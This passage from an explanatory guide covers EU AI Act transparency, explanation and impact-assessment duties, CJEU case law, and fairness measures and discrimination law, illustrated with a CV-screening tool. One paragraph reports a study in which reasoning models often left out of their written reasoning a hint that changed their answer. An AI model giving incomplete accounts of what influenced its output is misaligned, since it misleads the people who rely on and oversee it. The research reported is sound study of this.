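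Accuracy figures for particular groups matter most for fairness. Annex IV includes them in the technical file, subject only to a general "as applicable", while Article 13 includes them in the instructions "when appropriate". An authority might therefore see a gap between men and women that the employer never hears about. A provider could argue that figures for a very small group are too uncertain to publish. It is hard to justify leaving out a comparison of men and women in a hiring tool, but the provider makes the initial decision.

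Item (b)(iv) requires the instructions to describe, where applicable, the system's capabilities for explaining its output, but it does not oblige a provider to build an explanation function. A provider might therefore argue that a bare score with a known error rate is interpretable enough. For a CV-screening tool this argument seems weak, because a recruiter who sees only "44" cannot tell that the software misread a degree certificate.

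### What the applicant can find out

Article 26(11) requires only that deployers of Annex III systems that make or assist in decisions about people inform those people that they are subject to the system's use. Recital 93 in the Act's preamble adds that the notice should include the system's purpose, the type of decisions it makes and the right to an explanation. Employers must also inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace, for instance to decide on promotions.

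Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that a deployer bases on the output of an Annex III system, except systems for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, who must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then give that person "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. For example, an employer might explain that the tool scored all 1,000 applicants, that recruiters read only the top 100 applications, and that this applicant ranked 340th because the tool found no degree.

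BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper by the European consumer organisation, argues that such explanations must enable people to challenge a decision effectively. By that standard, the employer's answer above is useful because an applicant who does have a degree can object. An answer such as "our system considered your qualifications and experience" would give them nothing to contest.

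Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, and the GDPR has a similar one. An opinion piece published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that this overlap and the restriction to high-risk systems may limit the new right's practical effect. But the GDPR right concerns decisions based "solely" on automated processing, while Article 86 also covers decisions in which a recruiter took part. This difference is important for many hiring tools. The boundary is not sharp, because the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. Which right an applicant has may therefore depend on how closely recruiters follow the scores, which an ordinary system log doesn't record.

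It is also unclear when Article 86 takes effect. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so formally it has applied since 2 August 2026. Yet Article 6, which makes the systems in Annex III high-risk, does not apply until December 2027, so the right probably has little effect before then. The exemption for older models will have a longer-lasting effect. It covers "operators", which includes deployers as well as providers. If an employer uses a model that was on the market before December 2027 and has not changed significantly since, a rejected applicant could not invoke Article 86 and would have to rely on the GDPR.

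### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

The leading judgment on the GDPR right is the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as insufficiently creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The agency challenged the order in court, citing trade secrets, and lost in 2019. It still gave her no further information, and the city of Vienna declined to enforce the decision, saying the agency had already told her enough.

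The agency had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The information also showed that she had very good credit standing, which did not fit with the refusal. An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought that she should receive the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

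The CJEU held that the GDPR gives people a genuine right to an explanation of how an automated decision came about. The company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard, but the complexity of the calculation does not excuse the company from explaining it. The court said the right is meant to let people contest a decision, which they cannot properly do without understanding the reasons for it.

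For profiling like this, the judges suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far changes in their personal data would have changed the result. This is only an example of what the Austrian court might accept. If the agency's actual assessment differed from the result it had communicated, the agency also had to explain the difference.

The court ruled that a company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian rule that excluded access whenever it would endanger a trade secret was incompatible with this, because a national law cannot decide the outcome in advance.

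The ruling interprets the GDPR and isn't binding on how Article 86 is read. But both laws use the word "meaningful", and a judge interpreting Article 86 will probably start with this ruling. For an engineer, "actually applied" is the most demanding part, because it rules out both a plausible account of how such tools generally work and an accurate account of a different model version.

### What explanation methods can support

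The method that the CJEU suggested is called a counterfactual explanation. Suppose the CV-screening tool gives four points for each year of relevant experience, 20 for a degree and three for each matching skill. An applicant with five years, no degree and eight skills scores 20 + 0 + 24 = 44, and the cut-off is 60. With a degree, the applicant would have scored 64 and received an invitation. Nine years of experience would also have been enough (36 + 24 = 60), and so would 14 matching skills (20 + 42 = 62).

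All three statements are true, and the employer has to choose which to give. The statement about the degree may be most useful to an applicant whose degree the tool overlooked, while the one about skills may help someone who wants to apply again. None of them establishes that the job needs a degree. A counterfactual shows only what would have changed the result, so an applicant who thinks the criterion is unfair must argue that separately.

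Counterfactuals do not require a readable formula. An engineer can change one entry in the CV, run the model again and see whether the result changes. This makes counterfactuals unusually easy to verify, provided that the company has kept the input and the exact model version. If the employer invites the top 100 applicants instead of setting a fixed cut-off, the hundredth applicant's score can serve as the cut-off without revealing much about any rival.

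Other methods divide the score among the features. Shapley values, a widely used example from game theory, are computed by adding the features one at a time in every possible order and averaging the change each one causes. Suppose a model gives every applicant a baseline of 40 points and raises the score to 70 for those with both a degree and experience, but adds nothing for only one of them. Whichever feature is added second contributes 30 points and the first contributes none, so each receives an average of 15. Yet an applicant with both who lost the degree would lose all 30 points. The attribution divides the score correctly, but it would mislead an applicant who read it as the effect of having a degree.

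A provider can average such values over thousands of applicants to help describe how its model works in general, including whether a suspicious feature such as postal code has much influence. The values are a poor basis for explaining one rejection unless someone also checks what would have changed the decision.

With tools built on large language models, a third possibility is to ask the model for its reasons. Its explanation reads well but may leave out what influenced its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to one of the answers. When the hint made a model switch to that answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in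 39%.

Both models date from early 2025 and the task was a quiz, so the percentages don't show how often a current hiring tool would omit something. But the experiment does show that a coherent rationale is not evidence of the procedure "actually applied". If a hiring tool writes that an applicant lacked leadership experience, the provider can add such experience to the CV and see whether the score rises. The provider should repeat the test several times, since a language model may give different scores to the same CV.

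### Impact assessments and the public database

Some deployers must assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. *Article 27* imposes this duty on public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. *Recital 96* lists education, healthcare, social services and housing among the areas where private organisations may provide public services. A city council that screens job applicants with the CV tool would have to do this assessment, but an ordinary private company using the same tool would not.

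The assessment describes how the deployer will use the system, for how long and how often, who is likely to be affected, and what specific harms they might suffer. It also covers human oversight and what the deployer will do if the harms occur, including how people can complain. When identifying these harms, the deployer must take account of the information it received under Article 13. If the instructions a council receives contain no figures for older applicants, it can hardly assess the risk to them without running its own tests.

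The deployer then sends the results to the market surveillance authority, using a template from the AI Office, the European Commission department that helps enforce the Act. The Commission has said it is preparing guidelines that include this template.

Before the Omnibus, the assessment had to "complement" any data protection impact assessment under the GDPR. Deployers may now refer to or copy any parts of the GDPR assessment that already meet an obligation. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, welcomed the decision to keep the duty but warned that cross-references could become a shortcut that reduces the assessment to data protection risks. The new wording does not permit that, since deployers must still cover whatever the GDPR assessment leaves out. Whether they do so will depend largely on how closely the authorities read the assessments they receive.

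The EU database is the public's main source of information about Annex III systems. Providers must normally register a system there before selling it. Annex VIII, which Osborne Clarke reproduces with the recent amendments, requires the entry to include the system's intended purpose, a short description of the data and logic it uses and, except in law enforcement and migration, its instructions for use. Public authorities must also register their use of a system, with a summary of their impact assessment, and may not use a system they find is missing from the database.

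Private employers don't register their use, so an applicant who wanted to read a tool's accuracy figures in the database would first need to know which tool the employer used. Article 26(11) does not require the notice to name it. Systems that providers have exempted from the high-risk class still appear in the database, but under the Omnibus, providers no longer have to publish a summary of their reasons for the exemption or the countries where the system is on sale.

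### Keeping documents in step with the system

Software developers already had a format for some of this information, the model card, which Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). It is a short document that accompanies a trained model and describes the model's intended uses, test data and performance, broken down by groups and conditions where relevant. A model card for the CV-screening tool could supply several items for the instructions, but it would not cover the whole system, because the same model can be part of a tool that only sorts applications or one that rejects people automatically.

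Golpayegani, Hupont and colleagues designed *AI Cards* (2024) with the Act in mind. An AI Card describes a system in a particular use, including its technical details, context and risk management. It has a visual summary for people and a structured version that software can read. The structured version records accuracy as a labelled value for a specific system and test, rather than as a number in a paragraph of a PDF. A program can then compare that value with the latest results, or search hundreds of cards for systems that have no accuracy figures for women.

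Article 11 requires the provider to keep the technical file up to date but sets no interval, and a release pipeline may install several new versions in a day. If someone has to rewrite the accuracy section by hand, the document will soon describe a model no longer in use. The pipeline can instead copy version numbers and test results into the model card automatically, and block the release of any version whose card is out of date.

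Even with automation, a description of known limitations needs a person who understands what has changed, and an employer may keep using the copy of the instructions it downloaded two years ago. If the tool relies on another company's language model, that company may update the model without any change to the provider's own software. A document can also become wrong while the system stays the same, if applicants start to write their CVs differently. Only monitoring after release would reveal that.

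### Chatbots and generated content

Article 50 sets separate transparency duties that depend on what a system does, whether or not it is high-risk. The European Commission summarises them in its guidance on the article. Providers must design systems that interact directly with people so that users know they are dealing with AI, and must add machine-readable marks to AI-generated or manipulated content. Deployers must tell people when they are being exposed to emotion recognition, biometric categorisation or deepfakes. They must also disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest unless someone has reviewed it or taken editorial control.

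These duties have applied since 2 August 2026. Providers whose content-generating systems were on the market by then had until 2 December 2026 to add the marks. Many of these duties are easier to test than those in Article 13. A script can open a chat and check that the disclosure appears, or generate an image and look for the mark.

Article 50 does not require disclosure of the CV-screening tool if it only scores documents. If the provider adds a chatbot that interviews applicants, the chatbot must make clear that it is a machine, and the employer will separately have to inform applicants under Article 26(11) once the high-risk rules apply. A message that begins "I am an AI assistant" would satisfy the first duty but would not tell applicants that their answers affect their ranking.

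## Measuring unfair outcomes, and what discrimination law asks

An applicant who learns that a tool ranked them still cannot tell whether it treats people like them unfairly. Finding out requires comparing the tool's results between groups. Software teams do this with formulas called fairness measures, and courts also compare groups under discrimination laws much older than the AI Act. The bias checks in Article 10 depend on those laws, but *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) points out that the Act names no fairness measure for these checks.

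### Five measures applied to one tool

Suppose the CV-screening tool processes 1,000 applicants from group A and 500 from group B. Experienced recruiters consider 400 of the applicants in A suitable and 100 of those in B. These shares, 40% and 20%, are the groups' base rates. In both groups, the tool selects 80% of the suitable applicants and 10% of the unsuitable ones. It therefore selects 380 people from group A (320 suitable and 60 unsuitable) and 120 from group B (80 suitable and 40 unsuitable).

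| Measure | What must be equal in both groups | Group A | Group B | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | selected ÷ all applicants | 380 ÷ 1,000 = 38% | 120 ÷ 500 = 24% | No |
| Equal opportunity | suitable and selected ÷ all suitable | 320 ÷ 400 = 80% | 80 ÷ 100 = 80% | Yes |
| Equalised odds | the same as equal opportunity, plus unsuitable and selected ÷ all unsuitable | 80%, and 60 ÷ 600 = 10% | 80%, and 40 ÷ 400 = 10% | Yes |
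| Predictive parity | suitable and selected ÷ all selected | 320 ÷ 380 = 84% | 80 ÷ 120 = 67% | No |

The fifth measure, calibration, applies to scores rather than yes/no decisions. For every score *s* between 0 and 1, it requires that (suitable applicants with score *s*) ÷ (all applicants with score *s*) = *s* in each group. If 50 applicants in group B score 0.7, 35 of them should be suitable, and 70% of the applicants in group A who score 0.7 should be suitable too.

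Demographic parity requires that the same proportion of each group get an interview. Equal opportunity requires that suitable applicants have the same chance of an interview whichever group they belong to. Equalised odds adds the same requirement for unsuitable applicants. In hiring, this addition matters because each unsuitable person who gets an interview may take someone else's place. It matters more when a system imposes a burden, such as a fraud investigation, because it then requires that innocent people in each group be equally likely to be investigated.

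Predictive parity ensures that selected applicants are equally likely to be suitable, whichever group they come from. Here about one in six of the people selected from group A is unsuitable, compared with one in three from group B. Recruiters who notice this may start to distrust every selected applicant from group B. Calibration ensures that applicants with the same score are equally likely to be suitable, whichever group they come from.

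Each measure also depends on an assumption about the labels, which here are the recruiters' judgements of who is suitable. Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2023) explain these assumptions in *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law*. If a team chooses demographic parity, it assumes that the labels should not determine who gets the benefit, either because they are wrong or because they reflect past injustice. A team that chooses equalised odds accepts both the labels and the existing difference between the groups.

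Accepting the labels can hide serious unfairness. If the recruiters underrated group B, and 100 of its 400 "unsuitable" applicants were actually suitable, the true base rate would be 40% in both groups. If the tool selected 10% of these 100 people, as it does with everyone labelled unsuitable, it would select ten of them. In total, it would select 90 of group B's 200 suitable applicants, or 45%, compared with 80% in group A, yet the error rates in the provider's own report would still be equal.

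Some measures compare individuals instead of groups. Individual fairness requires similar people to get similar results, so the outcome of the check depends on how the team defines "similar". Counterfactual fairness requires that an applicant would have got the same result if they had belonged to another group. To test that properly, the team needs a theory of how group membership shapes the rest of a CV, such as which schools a person attended.

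Three people could use the table to describe the same tool differently, and all be truthful. The provider can advertise identical error rates. A rejected applicant from group B can object that the tool selects their group at 63% of group A's rate, and a recruiter can complain that selections from group B are less reliable. Meding warns of "fairness hacking", in which a user picks whichever measure makes a system look fair.

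### Why the measures conflict

The provider cannot escape this choice by building a better model, unless the model is nearly perfect. Write *p* for a group's base rate, *t* for the share of suitable applicants that the tool selects, and *f* for the share of unsuitable applicants that it selects. Then:

- share of applicants selected = *pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*
- share of those selected who are suitable = *pt* ÷ [*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*]

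For group A, the first formula gives 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.38, and the second gives 0.32 ÷ 0.38 = 0.84. For group B, they give 0.24 and 0.67.

Equalised odds requires *t* and *f* to be the same in both groups, so only *p* can vary. If the base rates differ, the selection rates must differ too, unless *t* equals *f*, which would make the tool no better than random selection. The share of suitable people among those selected must also differ, unless the tool never selects anyone unsuitable (*f* is zero) or never selects anyone suitable (*t* is zero). The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova described this second conflict, between predictive parity and equal error rates, in 2017.

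*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, proves a related result for scores. Three conditions can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or the prediction is perfect: calibration within each group, the same average score for suitable people in both groups, and the same average score for unsuitable people in both groups.

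The proof uses the fact that a group's calibrated scores add up to its number of suitable people. Let *x* be the average score of unsuitable people and *y* that of suitable people, in both groups. For every 100 applicants in group A, 60*x* + 40*y* = 40. For every 100 in group B, 80*x* + 20*y* = 20. The only solution to both equations is *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, so every unsuitable person scores 0 and every suitable person scores 1.

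Both results concern exact equality, so their practical importance depends on how far apart the base rates are. With base rates of 30% and 28% and the same error rates as before, the tool would select 31% of the first group and 30% of the second, and 77% and 76% of those selected, respectively, would be suitable. A provider could reasonably treat these differences as negligible, but with base rates of 40% and 20% it has to decide which measure to give up.

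For example, the provider could lower the cut-off for group B until the tool selected 90 of its 100 suitable applicants and 100 of its 400 unsuitable ones. Both groups would then have a selection rate of 38%. But the error rates would no longer match, and only 47% of the people selected from group B would be suitable according to the recruiters. If the recruiters' labels are right, the employer wastes many interviews. If the labels are wrong, some of the 100 people labelled unsuitable are good candidates whom earlier recruiters missed.

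### Direct and indirect discrimination

Four EU directives contain most of the relevant discrimination law. In employment, they protect six characteristics: racial or ethnic origin, sex, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. In access to goods and services, they protect only sex and racial or ethnic origin, as Weerts and colleagues explain. The directives therefore prohibit age discrimination in a hiring tool but not in a consumer loan. They do not cover income or social background. National laws may go further, and the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights has a longer list but mainly binds public bodies. A provider that sells to employers and banks in several countries needs a different list of groups to compare for each use.

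Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation because of a protected characteristic. It does not require intent, and the law allows very few exceptions. A tool that deducted points from applicants for being women would be a clear case.

Indirect discrimination arises when an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a "particular disadvantage". For example, a police force that rejects everyone shorter than 1.70 metres excludes far more women than men. Such a rule is lawful if it is objectively justified, meaning that the employer has a legitimate aim and the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. If a less discriminatory rule would achieve the same aim, the employer must use that one.

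The Dutch childcare benefits scandal, over which the government resigned in January 2021, illustrates the search for alternatives. The tax administration had used a risk model that included whether a parent held Dutch citizenship. According to Weerts and colleagues, the Dutch data protection authority found this discriminatory and said the model could instead have checked whether the parent was Dutch, an EU citizen registered in a Dutch municipality, or a holder of a valid residence permit. That factor follows the conditions for the benefit more closely. Finding it required knowledge of benefits law, which comparing error rates would not have provided.

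An employer would probably defend the CV-screening tool by pointing to its accuracy. Weerts and colleagues think a court might accept this, and they cite one scholar who expects most indirect discrimination by machine learning systems to pass the justification test. But they object that accuracy on a test set proves little if the labels are biased. In the example with 100 underrated applicants, the employer would be measuring accuracy against the judgements that the applicants dispute.

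In a discrimination case, the applicant must first present enough evidence to raise a presumption of discrimination. This evidence need not be statistical. The burden of proof then shifts to the employer. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2020) describes a German rule that gave job applicants who had done military service an advantage. The CJEU did not need statistics to find that the rule disadvantaged women, because only men had to serve.

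The two stages correspond roughly to different fairness measures. Selection rates, which demographic parity compares, can help raise the presumption of discrimination. Suitability and error rates become relevant mainly when the employer tries to justify the result. A provider that tests only equalised odds may therefore gather evidence for the employer's justification without knowing whether the selection rates would help raise a presumption in the first place.

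The law also limits how a provider may correct a disparity. If a provider sets a lower cut-off for women, the decision depends openly on sex, and a man who scored just below the men's cut-off could complain of direct discrimination. Weerts and colleagues compare such cut-offs with hiring quotas, which the CJEU has allowed only when they are flexible. Equalising selection rates by rejecting more people from the better-off group is also legally doubtful. In the example, cutting group A's selections from 380 to 240 would satisfy demographic parity without helping anyone in group B. When the court has found unequal treatment, it has required the employer to extend the benefit to the disadvantaged group rather than withdraw it from everyone else.

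### How courts judge a disparity

The best-known ruling on how large a disparity must be to count as indirect discrimination is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Regina v Secretary of State for Employment, ex parte Nicole Seymour-Smith* (1999), case C-167/97. In 1985 the United Kingdom began to require two years' employment for any claim of unfair dismissal, a condition that 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met that year. Nicole Seymour-Smith and Laura Perez lost their jobs in 1991 after about 15 months, so they could not claim.

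The court held that the best approach is to compare the proportions of men who do and do not meet the condition with the same proportions for women. The figures would suggest discrimination if a "considerably smaller percentage" of women than of men could meet it. The judges thought that, on the face of it, the 1985 figures did not show this. But they added that a smaller gap might be enough if it persisted over a long period, and left that question to the British courts.

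In *Regina v. Secretary of State for Employment, ex parte Seymour Smith* (2000), three of five judges in the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, found the gap considerable and two did not. It had stayed between 7.1 and 8.8 percentage points from 1985 to 1991. Lord Nicholls, in the majority, called the figures "in borderline country", but was not willing to dismiss a gap that had affected the country's whole workforce for seven years. The women still lost, because the majority accepted that the government could reasonably have expected the rule to encourage recruitment.

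In other cases the CJEU has looked only at the people who suffer the disadvantage. Wachter and colleagues list rulings on part-time workers in which women made up 87% or more of those affected, and another in which 80% was enough. One of the court's advisers, known as advocates general, thought that 60% would probably be far too low. The choice of comparison can decide the case, as these figures for the CV-screening tool and the British rule show:

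| Comparison | CV-screening tool | British rule, 1985 |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate of the better-off group | 38% | 77.4% |
| Success rate of the worse-off group | 24% | 68.9% |
| Gap | 14 points | 8.5 points |
| Success rates, worse-off ÷ better-off | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| Failure rates, worse-off ÷ better-off | 76 ÷ 62 = 1.23 | 31.1 ÷ 22.6 = 1.38 |
| Worse-off group's share of everyone who fails | 38% | about 47% |

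The CV-screening tool is much worse than the British rule when judged by success rates, but the British rule is worse when judged by failure rates. On the last comparison, both fall well short of the 80% or more in the other cases. The tool does so largely because group B makes up only a third of applicants and so can hardly dominate the rejections. Wachter and colleagues object to examining the disadvantaged group alone for the same reason, and this approach works particularly badly for ethnic minorities.

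Courts also have to decide which population the statistics should describe. The CJEU rejected figures on part-time workers in Berlin because the disputed rule applied throughout Germany. A CV-screening tool makes this harder, since a provider may sell one model to 50 employers. Selection rates for two groups could be equal when the 50 employers' figures are combined, yet far apart at the one employer where a rejected applicant sues.

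National statistics can sometimes help an applicant who has no access to the employer's figures. ERA (2026), an academy that trains judges in EU law, cites a 2019 case about redundancy pay for people on part-time parental leave, in which the CJEU relied on national figures showing that more women than men take such leave. An applicant who discovered that a tool deducts points for parental leave could make a similar argument without seeing the tool's results.

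The court has not since replaced these judgements with a number. In a case on Spanish social security benefits for part-time workers, the Court of Justice of the European Union (2019) held that a disadvantage exists when a rule affects a "significantly greater proportion" of one sex.

### The four-fifths rule

Engineers looking for a numerical threshold often find the four-fifths rule, which US federal agencies issued in 1978 as a guideline for deciding which hiring practices to examine more closely. Under the rule, the agencies generally regard a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. In the example, 80% of group A's rate is 30.4%, so the tool would have to select at least 152 people from group B to pass, but it selects only 120.

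The rule has no such standing in the EU. Wachter and colleagues contrast this American rule of thumb with the case-by-case approach of European courts. A provider can use 0.8 as an internal warning threshold, but the Seymour-Smith case shows why treating it as a safe limit would be unwise. The British figures had a ratio of about 0.9, well above 0.8, yet three of the five judges found the disparity considerable under EU law. A ratio below 0.8 doesn't establish discrimination either, since the employer may be able to justify the disparity.

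The ratio also depends on how often the tool selects anyone. Selecting 2% of one group and 1% of another gives a ratio of 0.5, a clear failure, although the gap is one percentage point. Selecting 98% and 80% gives a ratio of 0.82, a pass, so a team that monitors only the ratio of selections would miss that people in the second group are ten times as likely to be rejected.

### Proxies and overlapping groups

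Discrimination law treats some proxies more strictly than others. In 2017 Amazon was developing a recruitment tool that marked down CVs mentioning a women's chess team or a women's college. Amazon said it never used the tool. Weerts and colleagues argue that if an employer in the EU had used it, a court might have treated the case as either direct or indirect discrimination. The CJEU has ruled that rejecting someone for being pregnant is direct sex discrimination, because pregnancy is inseparable from sex. Attendance at a women's college seems almost as closely linked to sex. If the court found direct discrimination, the employer could not defend the tool by showing it was accurate.

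The CJEU has treated ethnic origin differently. In *Jyske Finans* (2017), a Danish lender demanded extra identification from an EU citizen born outside the EU. The court held that country of birth alone does not indicate ethnic origin.

In December 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled in case C-417/23 that a combination of criteria can amount to ethnic origin, even if the people it covers belong to many ethnic groups. The case concerned a Danish law that reduces public family housing in certain areas. One condition is that "immigrants from non-Western countries and their descendants" have made up more than half of the residents for five years (CJEU press release, *Prohibition of discrimination*, 2025). *Race, Housing, and the Limits of EU Anti-Discrimination Law* (de Vries and Ganty, 2026) explains that the court treated this category as a combination of birthplace,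 parents' birthplace and nationality, and Danish views of which countries are Western. The CJEU left the final decision to the Danish court but gave it little room to find no direct discrimination.

The ruling could matter for software, because models routinely combine many weak clues. A CV-screening model might give little weight to birthplace, first language or foreign schooling individually, yet penalise the combination heavily. However, the Danish category was explicit in the law, and the court did not consider patterns that a model learns from data. The court also held that a higher risk of losing one's home is less favourable treatment, even for tenants who keep theirs. By analogy, an applicant might argue that a lower score is a disadvantage in itself, even if they still got the interview.

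de Vries and Ganty criticise the court for insisting on several characteristics, since people also discriminate on the basis of a single one, such as a surname. For a provider the consequence is practical. Removing all but one proxy from a model might take it outside the legal definition of ethnic discrimination while leaving much of the harm in place.

Some people are disadvantaged because of their connection to someone else. In September 2025 the CJEU ruled in favour of an Italian station operator who needed fixed working hours to care for her severely disabled son. Agence Europe's *Court of Justice of EU extends protection against indirect discrimination* reports that this protection now covers the parents of disabled children. Mondaq's *The European Court of Justice extends protection against discrimination by association* warns employers about criteria such as flexibility and availability.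 A CV-screening tool that rewards availability for night shifts could disadvantage these parents. The provider would not notice, because its test data almost certainly do not record who has a disabled child.

Overlapping groups pose a different problem. Among 400 applicants, 100 in each of four groups, the tool might select 40 majority women, 20 majority men, 20 minority women and 40 minority men. Women and men would then have the same selection rate of 30%, as would the majority and the minority. Yet minority women would be only half as likely to be selected as majority women or minority men.

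EU law may offer these women little help. In *Parris* (2016), the CJEU held that there can be no combined discrimination on grounds of age and sexual orientation if neither can be proved separately. Weerts and colleagues find that the court has so far failed to recognise intersectional discrimination explicitly, while Meding considers the question open. A provider may still make the comparison, but small samples make this difficult. Even if each of the six characteristics protected in employment had only two values, they would form 64 combinations. The 1,500 applicants in the main example would average 23 per combination, with far fewer for most minorities. A provider therefore has to choose the combinations that matter most for the job and country, and a court may later consider a different one.

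### Can software decide what is discriminatory?

Wachter and colleagues answer no. Their argument starts from what a claimant has to prove and what a court has to decide:

1. The claimant must identify a disadvantaged group, and courts decide case by case which groups count.
2. Someone must choose the people to compare that group with. In cases about ethnic origin the CJEU has demanded a specific, concrete comparison. A Swedish court, considering a language requirement for a job, accepted that the rule could disadvantage anyone who was not Swedish.
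3. The disadvantage must be serious enough, but no fixed threshold exists. Courts weigh the kind of harm, its severity and the number of people affected.
4. Courts choose which evidence to accept. It may consist of statistics, common sense, tests with matched applicants or circumstantial evidence.
5. Even a proven disadvantage may be lawful if the employer can justify it, which again depends on the facts.
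6. This flexibility is deliberate. It lets judges take account of a country's history and social conditions.

An automated test needs fixed answers to all these questions before it runs. Wachter and colleagues conclude that no such test can reproduce the legal judgement. A provider that writes its own threshold into the code would also be making a decision that the law leaves to judges.

The third premise has strong support in the case law. Besides the split in the House of Lords, Weerts and colleagues describe a case in which a cut to large pensions mainly affected older men. The advocate general saw no particular disadvantage, since men had more of these pensions only because they earned more. She also thought a weaker justification would be enough for a measure that does not worsen existing inequality. On this reasoning, the same gap could count for more when it harms a historically disadvantaged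 group. A formula that treats groups A and B symmetrically cannot account for this.

The sixth premise is easier to dispute. Wachter and colleagues themselves report that judges' flexibility has produced contradictory tests and uneven protection across Europe. Some of this variation may reflect real differences between cases, but when two courts use different comparisons on similar facts, local conditions may not be the reason. One could accept that judges should have the last word and still want them to use the same statistics.

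Wachter and colleagues propose something close to this. They want everyone to start from a standard set of figures, which the court would then interpret. They prefer conditional demographic disparity, a measure that compares outcomes between groups after sorting people by a factor that might legitimately explain the difference.

Suppose each of the 1,500 applicants had applied for one of two jobs, and the tool selects 52% of each group's applicants for the first job and 17% for the second. In group A, 600 people applied for the first job and 400 for the second, so the tool selects 312 + 68 = 380. In group B, 100 applied for the first and 400 for the second, so it selects 52 + 68 = 120. These totals are the same as before, but there is no disparity within either job.

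Whether this shows that the tool is fair depends on why so few people from group B applied for the first job. If they preferred the second job, there may be no unfairness. If the employer advertised the first job mainly to group A, grouping applicants by job hides the unfairness. Grouping applicants by "years of unbroken employment" could similarly hide a disadvantage for women who took parental leave. The measure shows which explanation was chosen, but someone still has to justify that choice.

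The argument against automation applies most strongly to a provider that treats a passed test as proof of legality. Fairness measures are still useful as warnings. A gap of 38% to 24% is a reason for the provider to check the labels, look for proxies and search for a less discriminatory design before any court is involved. Weerts and colleagues also reject a single threshold for compliance, and advise teams to ask why a particular distribution of benefits and burdens is right.

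Fairness measures can also serve as evidence of discrimination, and they may be needed more for software than for human decisions. A person turned away by a prejudiced manager may sense what happened, or see who got the job. Wachter and colleagues argue that people disadvantaged by an algorithm often have no such clue, so statistics may have to become the normal way to detect discrimination.

A Dutch case shows how such evidence can be used. A student complained that face recognition in her university's online exam software often failed to recognise her, apparently because of her dark skin. In an interim judgment in 2022, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that her experience, combined with published research on the uneven performance of face recognition, was enough to raise a presumption of indirect discrimination, which the university had to rebut. In its final decision in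 2023, the institute accepted the university's evidence that the software had not disadvantaged her.

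## Why the Act leaves the thresholds to the provider

The AI Act requires a provider to set its limits on disparity before it runs the tests, but gives it no figure to start from. A court, by contrast, decides whether a disparity was too large after the harm has happened and both sides have presented their evidence.

### Where the Act demands a threshold

Article 9(8) requires testing against thresholds set in advance, according to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 9*. The thresholds must be "probabilistic", which the Act doesn't explain, and must suit the system's intended purpose. For the CV-screening tool, such a threshold might require the provider to be 95% confident that the tool selects at least 75% of suitable applicants. Setting the threshold in advance stops a provider from seeing a result of 71% and then declaring that 70% is enough. An inspector can check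 the order by comparing the dates on the files, but developers who have worked on a model for months usually know roughly how it will score, so they could still choose a threshold they expect it to meet.

Article 9(5) requires that the residual risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, "is judged to be acceptable". Residual risk is the risk that remains after the provider has taken its safety measures. The requirement doesn't specify who makes this judgment, but for most Annex III systems the provider does.

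Article 15(1) requires accuracy to be "appropriate". Engineers use "accuracy" for the share of predictions that are correct, but *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Commission's request for standards for the Act defines it more broadly, as a system's capability to perform the task for which it was designed. A high percentage of correct predictions is therefore not enough if the system fails at that task. Article 15(3) requires accuracy levels to be declared, but it doesn't set a minimum either.

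Article 8(1) also requires providers to take account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art". Teichmann (2026), in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, combines this with Article 9(5) to derive the safety engineering principle "as low as reasonably practicable". Under this principle, a provider must keep reducing a risk until the burden of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. As methods improve, further reductions become practicable, so a bias that is acceptable today may be unacceptable in a few years.

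The wording only partly supports this reading. Article 9(5) requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible", which makes no allowance for cost, while Article 9(4) refers to an "appropriate balance". The state of the art also shows only what is achievable. If the best CV-screening tools on the market overlook a third of good applicants, a new tool that does the same matches the state of the art but may still not be good enough to use on people.

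### How a provider arrives at a number

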